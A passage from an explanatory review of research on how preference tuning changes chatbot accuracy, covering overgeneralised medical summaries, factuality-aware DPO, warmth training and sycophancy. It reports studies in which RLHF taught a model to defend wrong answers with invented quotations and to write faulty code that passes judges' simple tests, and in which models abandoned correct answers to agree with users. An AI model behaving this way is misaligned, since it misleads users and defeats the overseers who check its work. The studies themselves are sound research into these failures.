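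The newest general-purpose models have overall scores but no separate scores for context-seeking. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. The top five, which included Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, were statistically tied, with scores between 0.61 and 0.63. Even these models missed more than a third of the available points, but the totals don't show how many they lost by not asking for context. In three model families, the newest release scored slightly lower than the one before it.

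GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to ask for needed context than either older models or doctors did, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). A panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 replies written by different models and by other doctors, who had unlimited time and internet access. The announcement doesn't give the rates, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. Still, the result suggests that a widely used chatbot can learn to ask for context, probably because doctors' feedback now rewards it.

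A good score should also depend on how a model reaches the right answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) is a benchmark that penalizes models for each unnecessary turn. On it, Llama 4 Scout often worked out what the user meant but scored poorly because it took too long or asked poor questions.

### Lost qualifications

The second form of context-flattening removes details from the claim itself. A trial might show that a certain dose of a drug helped a certain group of patients for six months. If a chatbot reports only that the drug "is effective", it leaves out the details a reader needs to judge whether the result applies to them.

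Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- dropping a quantity or a specific group, so that a result about some patients seems to apply to all
- changing the past tense to the present, as in "reduced" to "reduces"
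- turning a finding into a recommendation

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the newer models' summaries of them, contained at least one such broad conclusion. For the last column, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
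| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions, and roughly doubled the odds across the study. When ChatGPT and DeepSeek models summarized 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for other doctors. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had been with summaries by journalists or press officers.

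Some of these changes matter much more than others. One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug effective and safe for such patients, without mentioning the dose or the 26 weeks. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a summary about weight-loss surgery but kept the comparison group and the restriction to adults with obesity. Both count as overgeneralisations. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader claims were justified, so the table shows only how often summaries went beyond the original wording.

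Many of the overgeneralised summaries included hedges like "suggests" or "may". A chatbot can sound suitably cautious about a claim while applying it to far too many people, so counting epistemic hedges would not detect lost qualifications.

#### Is preference tuning to blame?

The study compared only finished products, not base models or intermediate training stages, so it can't show that preference tuning caused the overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest it as a possible cause, because raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to precise but complicated ones. They also suggest that further training may have made models lose earlier skills.

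Two of their results count against a simple version of the first explanation. Claude models have also been through preference tuning, but their summaries were not significantly broader than the original abstracts. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.7 to 0 also reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Training alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model overgeneralises. Scientists often overstate their own findings too, so a base model could learn to do this from published papers.

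The first form may have other causes too. SFT examples usually show an assistant answering straight away. In UltraChat, the dataset Shaikh and colleagues used, only about 12% of examples contained any question from the assistant. SFT can also narrow the range of views a model expresses. Olmo 3 Think lost 78% of its variety on one set of contested questions about values, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to its narrow SFT data.

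Researchers could separate these causes by giving a model the same question after each stage of training, with and without one important fact about the asker, such as a stomach ulcer in the question about ibuprofen. If the SFT model changed its advice and the preference-tuned one didn't, preference tuning would be the likely cause.

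## Do answers become more accurate or only more convincing?

Preference tuning can make answers more accurate, more convincing, or both. The result depends largely on whether the people or models comparing the answers can tell true claims from false ones. Early tuned models were clearly more truthful than the models they came from, and developers can raise accuracy further by rewarding it directly. Ordinary preference labels improve accuracy less reliably. Training on them often leads a model to make more claims, both true and false, and in some experiments it made wrong answers harder to spot.

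### The first gains in truthfulness

The early case for preference tuning rests on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's own. They then trained GPT-3, using the examples for SFT and the rankings for RLHF. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

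These figures compare a model that went through both SFT and RLHF with one that went through neither, so they can't show how much RLHF contributed. RLHF also lowered scores on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation from French, although mixing in some of the original next-word training greatly reduced these drops. InstructGPT still made up facts and could treat a false premise in a question as true.

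Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model had almost certainly learned fewer facts, so the contractors must have preferred its answers for another reason, probably because it did what they had asked.

### More true claims and more false ones

A tuned model may give longer answers, which can contain both more correct claims and more invented ones. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *FLAME* with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They trained it with SFT on 3,200 answers written by people, then with DPO on pairs of answers that the SFT model itself had scored for how well they followed the instruction. Each version wrote biographies of 183 people, and an automatic checker split each biography into claims and tested them.

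The table also includes versions tuned on a second kind of pair, in which the chosen answer had the larger share of true claims.

| Training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Average share true | Preferred to ordinary DPO on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| SFT, then ordinary DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | – |
| SFT, then DPO for facts only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
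| SFT, then DPO for both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |

Ordinary DPO added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones to the average biography, so about 70% of the added claims were false. On another set of knowledge questions, the same tuning added 6.9 true claims and only one false one. The difference may come from how much information the model had about each topic. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed biography full of errors, while the version tuned for both goals wrote a shorter one. For a well-known actor, all the versions wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

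Tuning for facts alone made the biographies more accurate but the model less useful in general. An LLM judge preferred the fact-tuned model to the ordinary DPO model in only 40.8% of comparisons. Tuning for both facts and general preferences avoided that loss.

More surprisingly, Lin and colleagues found in a pilot study that tuning a model to prefer more accurate answers could make it less accurate. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote biographies, 39.1% of its claims were true, compared with 55.4% when it could look things up. They then tuned the model to prefer the biographies written with lookup over those written without it. The tuned model, which could not look anything up, got only 23.5% of its claims right. When they instead tuned it to prefer the more accurate of its own attempts over the less accurate ones, it got 41.6% right.

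The looked-up biographies probably contained facts the model had never learned, so training on them taught it to produce specific-sounding details whether or not it had any basis for them. This can make a model less accurate even when the training examples are accurate.

### Rewarding truth directly

*FLAME* took the idea of choosing between a model's own attempts by their accuracy from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, in which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had proposed it for DPO. According to Lin and colleagues, the earlier work looked only at facts and overlooked that such training could make a model worse at following instructions. *FLAME* applied the factual pairs only to requests that needed a factual answer, not to requests for stories, for example.

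*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents F-DPO, a newer method that changes the preference labels. It starts from the Skywork preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini marked every answer as factual or false, and F-DPO uses these marks in two ways.

The first is label flipping. Suppose the chosen answer names Sydney as Australia's capital and calls it the country's "most iconic city", while the rejected answer just says "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would train the model towards the Sydney answer, but F-DPO swaps the labels so that the model is trained towards "Canberra". If both answers are factual, or both are false, F-DPO keeps the original preference.

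The second is a factuality margin, which makes the model learn more from pairs where only one answer is factual. For each pair, DPO tracks how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer:

m = ln(π(chosen) / π(rejected)) − ln(π₀(chosen) / π₀(rejected))

As before, π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model. Ordinary DPO minimises −ln σ(βm). F-DPO minimises

−ln σ(β(m − λΔh))

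where Δh is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one false, and 0 if they have the same mark. The number λ sets how much further the model must separate a true answer from a false one. In the main experiments it was 100.

The slope of this formula, which is proportional to σ(β(λΔh − m)), determines how strongly a pair still affects the model. With β = 0.1 and m at its starting value of 0, this factor is 0.5 for a pair with matching marks and almost 1 for a true-versus-false pair. When m reaches 30, the factor has fallen to about 0.05 for the pair with matching marks. For the true-versus-false pair it is still above 0.99, and it doesn't fall to 0.5 until m reaches 100. The model therefore keeps learning from differences in truth long after differences in style have stopped having much effect.

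To get enough such pairs, Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model insert errors into correct answers. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 contained one factual answer and one false one. They tuned seven models that had already been trained as assistants and tested them on held-out questions from the same data. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factuality, and the table shows how many scored below 5.

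| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO gave more factual results than ordinary DPO for all seven, and improved on the starting model for six. Both parts of the method helped. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with label flipping alone, 3.2% with the margin alone, and 0.8% with both.

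The gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 everyday requests on which most of the models already made few errors. F-DPO still beat ordinary DPO for six of the seven models. But the error rate of Qwen3-8B, which had improved most in the first test, rose slightly, from 1.7% before tuning to 3.0%, a difference of about ten answers.

GPT-4o-mini both marked the training data and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that it scores highly. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings in a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but it applied a very broad definition of factuality. Under the instructions for marking the training data, vague or incomplete answers counted as false. In one test, an answer that agreed to explain how to break an agency's encryption got 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, while a refusal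 got 9. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more refusals or fuller answers.

TruthfulQA gives better evidence because its multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before tuning, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. In this case, whether preference tuning raised or lowered accuracy depended on the choice of labels.

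### When wrong answers become more convincing

The best-known evidence that preference tuning rewards answers for looking right comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew which answers were right.

In the reading comprehension task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers and editors, who had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money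 for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for reading comprehension, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people checking programs had mostly written simple tests.

| | Reading, task judgements | Reading, arena votes | Programming |
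|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that judges approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's real accuracy barely changed in any of the three setups. With the first reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

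The programming judges spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Most judges, not just a few gullible ones, made more mistakes after RLHF (between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setup). The last row of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares errors on the same material.

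Before RLHF, the model's wrong answers sometimes supported one option at first and the other by the end. After RLHF, they supported the wrong option throughout and backed it with invented quotations or statistics that sounded relevant. The model's faulty programs also became harder to read and more likely to pass simple tests. One of them passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's attempt at the same task failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

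Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward, which is closer to RLVR than to preference tuning. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers were much less misleading than under the imperfect rewards. But in the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing because the training had not rewarded good ones. Judges often marked themselves as unsure.

#### Did the experiment give the model a fair chance?

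In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later checked the code and reported serious problems with the reading task. The training program cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left 86% to 88% of the questions without the information needed to answer them. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to give the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

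They then repeated the version based on arena votes, this time giving both the chatbot and the reward model the whole passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounted for most of the gain.

The original team defends its design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the same critique. The team argues that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates raters who have no time to check long sources. That situation is reasonable to study, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention the missing text.

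The new results undermine the claim that standard RLHF leaves accuracy unchanged. They are weaker evidence on whether it makes the remaining errors more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges. Their corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would believe those answers. The new results also cast less doubt on the programming result. The program cut short about a third of the prompts and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

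The original experiment is still good evidence for the narrower claim that if a reward can't depend on whether an answer is true, optimization can make wrong answers more persuasive, and people with three minutes and the source in front of them will often believe those answers.

### Fewer unanswered questions

A model can also become less reliable by answering questions it would once have avoided. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared early models with later ones that were larger and had more training to follow instructions. The later models answered more questions correctly and avoided fewer. But when they failed, they were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer than to avoid the question, and people checking the answers often missed errors on difficult questions.

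Right and wrong answers can both increase when a model avoids fewer questions. Suppose an early model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and avoids the other 40. A later model gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and avoids five. The later model is more useful overall, and 63% of the answers it gives are right, close to the earlier 67%. But if avoided questions count as failures, the share of failures that look like real answers has risen from a third to seven-eighths.

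These comparisons can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because model size and human feedback increased together. The models are also old. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models, but these examples don't show how common the problems were.

Newer models hold back more often in some situations. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out. With each step towards vaguer descriptions, the share of turns on which the model placed a piece fell by about 24 percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, compared with nine for GPT-4.1.

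The models did much worse when the description was clear but the board contained similar-looking pieces. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points with each step that made the pieces more alike, yet the models kept placing them almost as often. On the original puzzles, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. The newest model was therefore less cautious than GPT-5, but we can't tell how much preference tuning contributed to this without access to the stages of training.

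Current models can become more accurate between releases, as GPT-5.3 Instant did, but that update changed too many things at once to show the effect of preference labels alone.

### What persuades readers

People tend to trust plain statements about as much as explicitly confident ones, and a friendly manner may make false statements more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one of several prepared questions and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who used a more conversational version of the assistant found the information more credible.

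Liao and Sundar's experiment shows why tuning a chatbot for pleasant conversation could be risky, since the same error becomes more believable without any better evidence for it. But they set the chatbot's manner themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that preference tuning produces it. A warmer tone might also cause a model to make more errors or to agree with its user's mistakes, but that is a separate question.

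Some participants could also click a button to verify the answer, and nearly half of those with the option did. Trust fell only among people who clicked. A small warning icon by itself did not lower it. Where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Wording can also help readers notice errors. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle task and asked what they would do next. The AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time. Most participants couldn't see which piece it had placed, so they had to rely on its message.

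| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Precise description, with hedges on wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Precise description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Those messages often repeated the person's own vague description, so they gave no sign of a mistake. A precise description gave people something to compare with their request, though the AI sounded no less confident.

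The researchers then added expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves. On those moves, acceptance fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right moves hardly changed. Well-placed doubt could therefore reduce acceptance of wrong moves, but the researchers could place it well only because they knew which moves were wrong.

When the model's own uncertainty determined where to hedge, 31% of the hedges were on right moves, and people's acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. People also accepted a few more of the wrong moves that had no hedge, perhaps because they took its absence as a good sign.

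### How missed errors reach the next model

Raters who miss an error in a fluent answer may vote for that answer. A model trained on their votes then produces more errors of the kind they missed. Whether this happens depends on how many errors the raters catch.

Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong one that is better written. The rater notices the error with probability c and then always picks the correct answer. If the rater doesn't notice it, the better-written answer wins 70% of the time. The correct answer's win rate is

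c + 0.3(1 − c)

The labels favour correct answers once raters catch more than about 29% of errors (c = 2/7). Optimization amplifies small differences on either side of this threshold, so slightly better checking can make training reduce errors instead of increasing them. If raters catch 20% of errors, the correct answer wins 44% of comparisons, and training with β at 0.1 divides its odds by about 11. If they catch half, it wins 65%, and training multiplies its odds by about 490.

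The figures from Wen and colleagues show how a model could drift towards wrong answers. When the reward was based on arena votes, judges rejected about 53% of wrong answers before RLHF and 30% afterwards. In a simple example using these figures, the correct answer's win rate would fall from 67% to 51%, so a second round of labels from the same people would show almost no preference for correct answers. This is only an illustration, because Wen and colleagues didn't run a second round and their judges assessed one answer at a time.

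Errors can also become harder to spot while a model improves. If 100 answers contain 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and readers miss 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, they miss 12 of the 50 errors, or 24%. If training then removes 36 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, readers miss about eight of the remaining 14, or 60%. They now believe fewer false answers, even though they miss a larger share of the errors. A rise in that share therefore leaves readers worse off only if the total number of errors hasn't fallen much.

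This can't explain the results of the 2024 experiment, where accuracy barely changed. It may well apply to commercial chatbots, whose accuracy has improved. It would also mean that raters need to get better at checking answers just to keep their labels useful.

### What helps raters catch more errors?

More time should help the judges. Few people can properly read a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, in three minutes. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers for the reading task, so people can answer these questions given enough time. People who vote on public websites probably give the answers much less attention than the judges in the experiment did.

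Access to evidence matters at least as much. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, training raised accuracy by 23 points when both models were given the passage, whereas it had taught almost nothing before. The reward model had learned from ordinary arena votes, so a general preference for good answers can favour true ones when the relevant facts are available. The factuality reward in *FLAME* also uses evidence, looking up each claim before scoring an answer.

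How much a tool helps people judge answers depends on the checks they make with it. The programming judges could run the code but still approved nearly half of the wrong programs from the model trained with RLHF, because they mostly tested simple cases. Tests written in advance, covering large inputs and unusual cases, would have exposed them. The puzzle participants who could see the board accepted the fewest wrong moves but also rejected about a third of the right ones, so training on labels from people in that position would penalize some correct answers.

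There is less evidence on whether expertise helps. The programming judges were trained in the subject and still missed many errors in ten minutes, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare experts with beginners. Expertise probably helps most when judges have enough time, as the doctors in OpenAI's health evaluation did. Unhurried expert review is expensive, and developers can't get it for every pair of answers in a large dataset.

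Feedback from ordinary users is the hardest to trust on questions of fact, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Chandna and colleagues criticize the 2024 experiment but accept that optimizing for user feedback has already led chatbots in public use to mislead people. A developer could still use such feedback to learn which explanations people find clear, and get accuracy labels from raters or programs that can check the answers.

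## Can a change of tone alone cause factual errors?

Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make it less accurate, even when the training examples are supposed to keep the facts unchanged. This happened in all five models tested in the best-known experiment. A reply from October 2026 reported similar losses of accuracy after training on the same kind of conversations with no change of tone, so the training data probably causes part of the damage. Sycophancy is a clearer case, because agreeing with a mistaken user changes an answer's claims as well as its tone.

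### Five models trained to sound warmer

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to be more caring, informal and reassuring. They told it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then used SFT to train five finished assistants on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o and four open models ranging from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters.

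The original and warm models answered questions on general knowledge (TriviaQA), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), along with prompts that tested whether they would promote conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

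The gap widened when the user's message contained certain personal details or a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

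Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference. The article's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increases reach only about 10 points, and only when the user was sad or mistaken.

The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of asking models whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most answer that it's a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

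#### Was warmth the cause?

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in ways unrelated to tone. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors, but allowing for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

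In the most important check, the team rewrote the same replies in a colder tone (direct, concise and unemotional) and trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included cold versions of only two models.

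This is good evidence that the conversations themselves didn't cause the errors, since the warm and cold models learned from the same ones. But "direct and concise" differs from "caring and informal" in more than warmth. The cold GPT-4o also had a lower learning rate than the warm one, because its training was less stable, so it may have changed less. The two smallest models had no cold versions.

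### The case for blaming the data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the missing comparison is a model trained on the same replies in their original tone. The training conversations are long, casual exchanges, while the tests are mostly single factual questions. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can make a model do worse on the tests whatever the tone of the replies it was trained on.

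They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters twice each, once on the original replies and once on warm rewrites. The table shows how many points accuracy changed on three of the tests from the first study and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Test | Llama: original replies / warm | Qwen3: original replies / warm | DeepSeek: original replies / warm |
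|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |

On the three knowledge tests, the models lost an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. The training therefore lowered these models' scores whether or not the replies were warm.

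If the mismatch causes the errors, training on better-matched examples should cause fewer. Shi and colleagues wrote warm answers to 4,803 prompts on mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety and mental health. Training on these lowered scores on the three knowledge tests by only about half a point on average. Some of the prompts came from MedQA's training questions, which may have helped on that test, but scores also held steady on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, which supplied none of the prompts.

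Another version matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Its advantage was clearest on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. The uniformly warm version of Llama fell from 50% to 27%, while the version with varied tones scored 42%. For Qwen3, the warm version scored 22% and the varied version 51%; for DeepSeek, the scores were 55% and 62%. Uniform warmth may therefore make a model less honest even when its factual recall is intact. However, MASK has only 125 questions, so these scores are imprecise, and the firm examples also taught the models to correct people.

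#### Adding emotion to the question

To test how emotional messages affect accuracy, Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT from 1,664 questions in ten existing tests. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each question, which made 13,312 new versions. For example, one version of an arithmetic question about typing speed ends with a sentence describing the user as "drowning in despair".

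They tried these on Llama and DeepSeek, before and after training on the better-matched examples. The added emotion raised the MASK score in all six versions of the models, by 5 to 24 points, but lowered accuracy on medical reasoning problems in five of the six. The original Llama's accuracy fell the most, from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering.

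Warm training didn't make sad messages more harmful here. On the medical problems, sad messages lowered the original Llama's score by 14 points and the warm version's by 5. For DeepSeek, the drops were 9 and 4. These warm models had barely become warmer, though, which weakens the apparent conflict with the first study. On a five-point empathy scale for counselling answers, they gained only 0.14 and 0.09, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 for the models trained on warm casual conversations. Those warmer models, which are closer to the ones in the first study, weren't tested on EMOFACT.

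### Which of the original findings hold up?

The claim that warmth caused the errors is weakest for small models. Llama-8B is the only model in both studies. In the first, it had no cold version and also lost general knowledge. In the second, its TruthfulQA score fell by as much without any change of tone.

The case is stronger for the three larger models, because cold training on the same conversations did them little harm. Shi and colleagues cite the preprint but don't discuss its cold models. They also tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that the harm appeared in free-text answers, with little change on their multiple-choice test. On TriviaQA, which required free text in both studies, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 scored 4 points lower than the versions trained on unchanged replies. The warm version of DeepSeek scored 9 points higher,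 so this pattern isn't consistent either.

Prompting can change tone without any training data, and it supports part of the original finding. In the first study, instructions to be warm raised errors by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief, though the effect varied between models. Shi and colleagues gave similar instructions to Llama-8B, and its score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. GPT-4o mini fell from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA. Distribution shift in training can't explain these drops. However, the comparison prompt told the models to focus on accuracy, which probably widened the gap, and TriviaQA's strict marking can penalise a correct answer in unexpected words. When told to be warm only on emotional subjects, both models scored slightly higher on these tests than with the comparison prompt.

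The finding about false beliefs also stands, mainly because the reply didn't retest it. Its sycophancy test used opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research, which often have no correct answer for a model to abandon. The models already chose the user's view about 94% to 96% of the time before warmth training, so the training could hardly have raised that rate.

Training the same models, large and small, on unchanged, warm and cold versions of the same replies could reconcile the two studies. The unchanged replies aren't a perfect neutral control, because they came from older versions of ChatGPT and rewriting may have improved them as well as changing their tone.

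### What does this imply for preference tuning?

Both studies relied mainly on SFT with rewritten answers, so neither shows what happens when raters choose the warmer of two replies. The first does suggest that raters could cause errors without ever rewarding a false claim. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people who write warmly often soften truths and avoid disagreement, and that a model learning the tone may pick up these habits too. Preference tuning could have the same effect if raters often choose warm answers. It could also prevent these errors, since a preference pair can set a warm true answer against a warm false one, which SFT examples can't do.

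A drop in accuracy after preference tuning doesn't prove that the preferred style caused it. To test whether it did, a developer would need a second model for comparison, tuned on similar prompts but without the preference for that style.

In one experiment closer to preference tuning, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, with an LLM judge scoring each answer mainly for empathy. The judge also rated accuracy, but had no reference answers to check against. The empathy score of the model's counselling answers rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Scores fell from 35% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 26% to 20% on MASK, stayed at 77% on TruthfulQA, and rose from 61% to 63% on MedQA. This was a single run with no neutral reward for comparison, so the team's objection to the first study also applies here.

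### When pleasing the user changes the answer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that preference data encourages sycophancy. It found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

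"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy by using GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference dataset for 23 features, then estimating how much each feature affected people's choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

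The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. This may be partly because it scores fuller answers higher, since corrections that explained the mistake usually beat the sycophantic answer. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the sycophantic answer still beat the explained correction 45% of the time. People also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The tests were demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

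Some kinds of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. But using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds measured.

#### Do people reward agreement when the user is wrong?

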